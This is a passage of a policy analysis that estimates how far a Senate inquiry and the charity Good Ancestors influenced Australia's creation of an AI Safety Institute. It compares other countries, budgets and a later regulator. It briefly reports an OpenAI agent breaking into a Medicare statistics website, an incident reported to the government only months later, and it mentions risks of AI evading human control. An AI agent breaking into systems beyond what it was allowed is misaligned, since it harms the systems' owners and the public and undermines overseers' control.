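No minister appears to have publicly credited the inquiry with leading to the institute. The government came closest to acknowledging a link in its formal response, which lists Pocock's recommendation among those "addressed" in its section on safety and regulation.

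That list is weak evidence because it also includes Pocock's first recommendation, for a law on mandatory guardrails, and the committee's recommendation for an AI act. The government had done neither. "Addressed" seems to mean only that the section covered the same subject. The government did not say which recommendations it accepted or rejected. Officials from more than 20 agencies helped write the response after ministers had made their decision.

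Ministers' silence about the inquiry is only weak evidence against its influence, since ministers rarely give credit to an independent senator. The committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, was a Labor senator and could have raised the institute with colleagues in private. A researcher could get a firmer answer by interviewing former advisers to Husic and Ayres, or by asking a senator to question the department at an estimates hearing, where officials answer for their spending. The most useful thing to ask is when the department first proposed the institute, and why. The Seoul summit is the likely cause if that was in June 2024, but the inquiry looks much more important if it was in December 2024.

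### Rival causes

The international commitment is probably the best alternative explanation. Good Ancestors told the Treasury that the Seoul declaration "commits us to create or expand AI safety institutes". The declaration only supports such efforts, and it would also have allowed a research programme. But Australia was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, a few days before the Senate committee reported. Most of the other members already had an institute or were about to open one, so attending without one was probably awkward for Australian officials.

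The commitment does not explain why Australia took 18 months to act on it, and nothing obliged the government to act in late 2025 in particular.

The change of minister explains the date better. Husic had spent much of 2024 on mandatory guardrails, and Ayres took over when support for them was fading. The institute gave the government a safety measure to announce a week before it published a plan without an AI act. On this account, the institute was partly a substitute for an act, which was the committee's main recommendation. The inquiry could then have helped unintentionally, because its call for an act added to the pressure that the government relieved by creating the institute. This is speculative, though it fits the dates.

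Business influence could also explain why the government created an institute but no AI act. Companies would have had to comply with an act, but they could choose whether to work with an institute that had no powers. Several industry groups had told the committee to rely on existing laws, and the government did so. But ministers might have made the same choice simply because it was cheaper, so the outcome doesn't show that lobbying worked.

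The government's response to Pocock's four recommendations supports the idea that cost and difficulty mattered more than who was asking. By April 2026 it had set up the AI Safety Institute, the one recommendation that needed only money. It had not passed a guardrails law or banned AI in electoral material, and it was still consulting on copyright. It had also declined the AI act that was the committee majority's first recommendation. A single senator had more success with the institute than the majority had with its act, most likely because the institute was a much smaller request.

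These causes can also work together. Good Ancestors used the Seoul declaration to argue its case, and Pocock drew on Good Ancestors. Part of the charity's contribution may have been to remind the government of a commitment it could easily have forgotten. The charity also did this through its budget submission, which it could have made without a Senate inquiry.

### Countries that created institutes without an inquiry

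Other countries are the best guide to what Australia would have done anyway.

| Country | Institute | How it began | Had a legislative committee asked for one first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | The prime minister expanded an existing taskforce | No; the Commons committee had mainly asked for a bill |
| United States | November 2023 | The Biden administration announced it days after an executive order on AI | None known |
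| Japan | February 2024 | The government set it up after the Bletchley summit | None known |
| Singapore | May 2024 | The government gave the job to an existing research centre | None known |
| Canada | November 2024 | The government had promised the money that April | None known |
| South Korea | November 2024 | The government opened it six months after hosting the Seoul summit | None known |
| France | January 2025 | The government announced it shortly before hosting the Paris summit | None known |
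| India | January 2025 | The technology minister announced it | None known |
| Australia | November 2025 | The industry minister announced it after an election | Not the committee, but one of its six members had |

"None known" is weaker than "no" because English-language accounts could easily miss a committee report in Japanese or Korean. The European Union is a partial exception to the pattern. Its Parliament voted for an AI office before the Commission created one, but that office enforces rules as well as doing testing.

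Governments have usually created AI safety institutes themselves, often around an international summit. They do not usually need a committee's help, because an institute costs little, requires no legislation and gives a leader something to announce.

The record of the other countries that signed the Seoul declaration suggests that Australia had roughly a two in three chance of creating an institute by the end of 2025 without a Senate inquiry. Ten countries signed, and Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes. Of the other six besides Australia, four had one by the end of 2025 (Canada, France, Singapore and South Korea) and two did not (Germany and Italy). With only six countries, the data are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent. Australia's chance may have been higher than two in three because, unlike Germany and Italy, it could not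 rely on the EU's AI office.

The chance that the inquiry made the difference, given that the institute exists, is then

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

where P₁ is the chance of an institute with the inquiry and P₀ is the chance without it. This assumes that the inquiry never made an institute less likely. If P₀ is 67 per cent and the inquiry raised it to 75, the answer is about 11 per cent. If the inquiry raised it to 87 per cent, the answer is 23 per cent. The size of the increase is a guess, but a figure between one in ten and one in four seems reasonable. Someone who thinks Australia was unlikely to act alone might choose 40 and 60 per cent, which gives one in three.

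Good Ancestors may still have used its time well. If an institute is worth A$100 million to the public (an invented figure), a 10 per cent chance of having caused it is worth A$10 million, far more than a submission and a day at a hearing could cost. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the inquiry sped up the institute's creation or influenced its functions.

### Whether the institute is big enough

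The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, slightly below the low end of the range Good Ancestors had requested. Canada's institute received roughly A$11 million a year, and Britain's began with £100 million.

If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads (another invented figure), 20 of them would use two-thirds of the Australian budget and leave about A$2.5 million for computing and everything else. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists. A team of 20 could not test every important model in depth, but it could do useful work on a few problems, share results with larger institutes and explain them to ministers. The government also plans joint tests with other countries. The budget is reasonable for an advisory institute but small for one meant to check companies' claims independently.

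People who worry about severe risks can also object that the government's response did not discuss loss of control, even though the Senate committee had listed evading human control among the dangers of frontier models. In the response, the government promised to monitor emerging risks and mentioned its general framework for managing crises. It also said that AI would almost certainly amplify threats to national security and might create unknown ones.

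The omission soon looked worse, because on 18 June 2026, eleven weeks after the response, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The institute had no power to make companies report incidents, so even with a much larger budget it might not have heard about this one sooner.

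### A second inquiry and a regulator

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, with co-chairs from government and opposition. On 12 October, before finishing its report, the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the June breach.

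Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November, 29 days after the letter. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce legal standards, with financial penalties, for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security throughout a model's development and use, and quickly report incidents such as a model acting against its developers' intentions. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the plan includes independent checks of frontier models.

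This looks like a much faster success than the Senate inquiry, and the order of events and the wording fit better. But the rival explanation is also much stronger. An AI agent had broken into a government website, and its developer had kept quiet about it for three months. Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the breach, and he also accepted recommendations from a separate government inquiry into it. Most prime ministers would have seen the need for change without a committee.

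The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) describes an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers knew the letter's contents and could influence them, a close match in wording might mean that the committee had recommended what the government already planned. Anyone who uses the wording test should therefore also check whether the government influenced the committee.

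The committee's final report came out about two weeks after Albanese's announcement. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and support for the regulator. The committee acknowledged that the prime minister had already announced the regulator, so the final report cannot have caused that decision, though it can still affect the details. A permanent committee would probably matter more in the long run, because it could question ministers each year about what the institute and the regulator had found.

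The government has not yet settled how the two bodies will fit together. The regulator could absorb the institute, or the institute could stay separate and gain a legal right to see models and incident reports. Under the Senate's three-month rule, the government's reply to the joint committee is due around late February 2027. The regulator's enforcement powers will need an act of Parliament, and because Labor lacks a Senate majority, it will need votes from the Greens or the Coalition. The Senate often sends bills to its committees for a short inquiry before voting, and Monk found that governments accepted a larger share of recommendations from reports on bills than from reports on policy. An inquiry into the regulator's bill could therefore give researchers a better chance to influence its design than either of the earlier inquiries.
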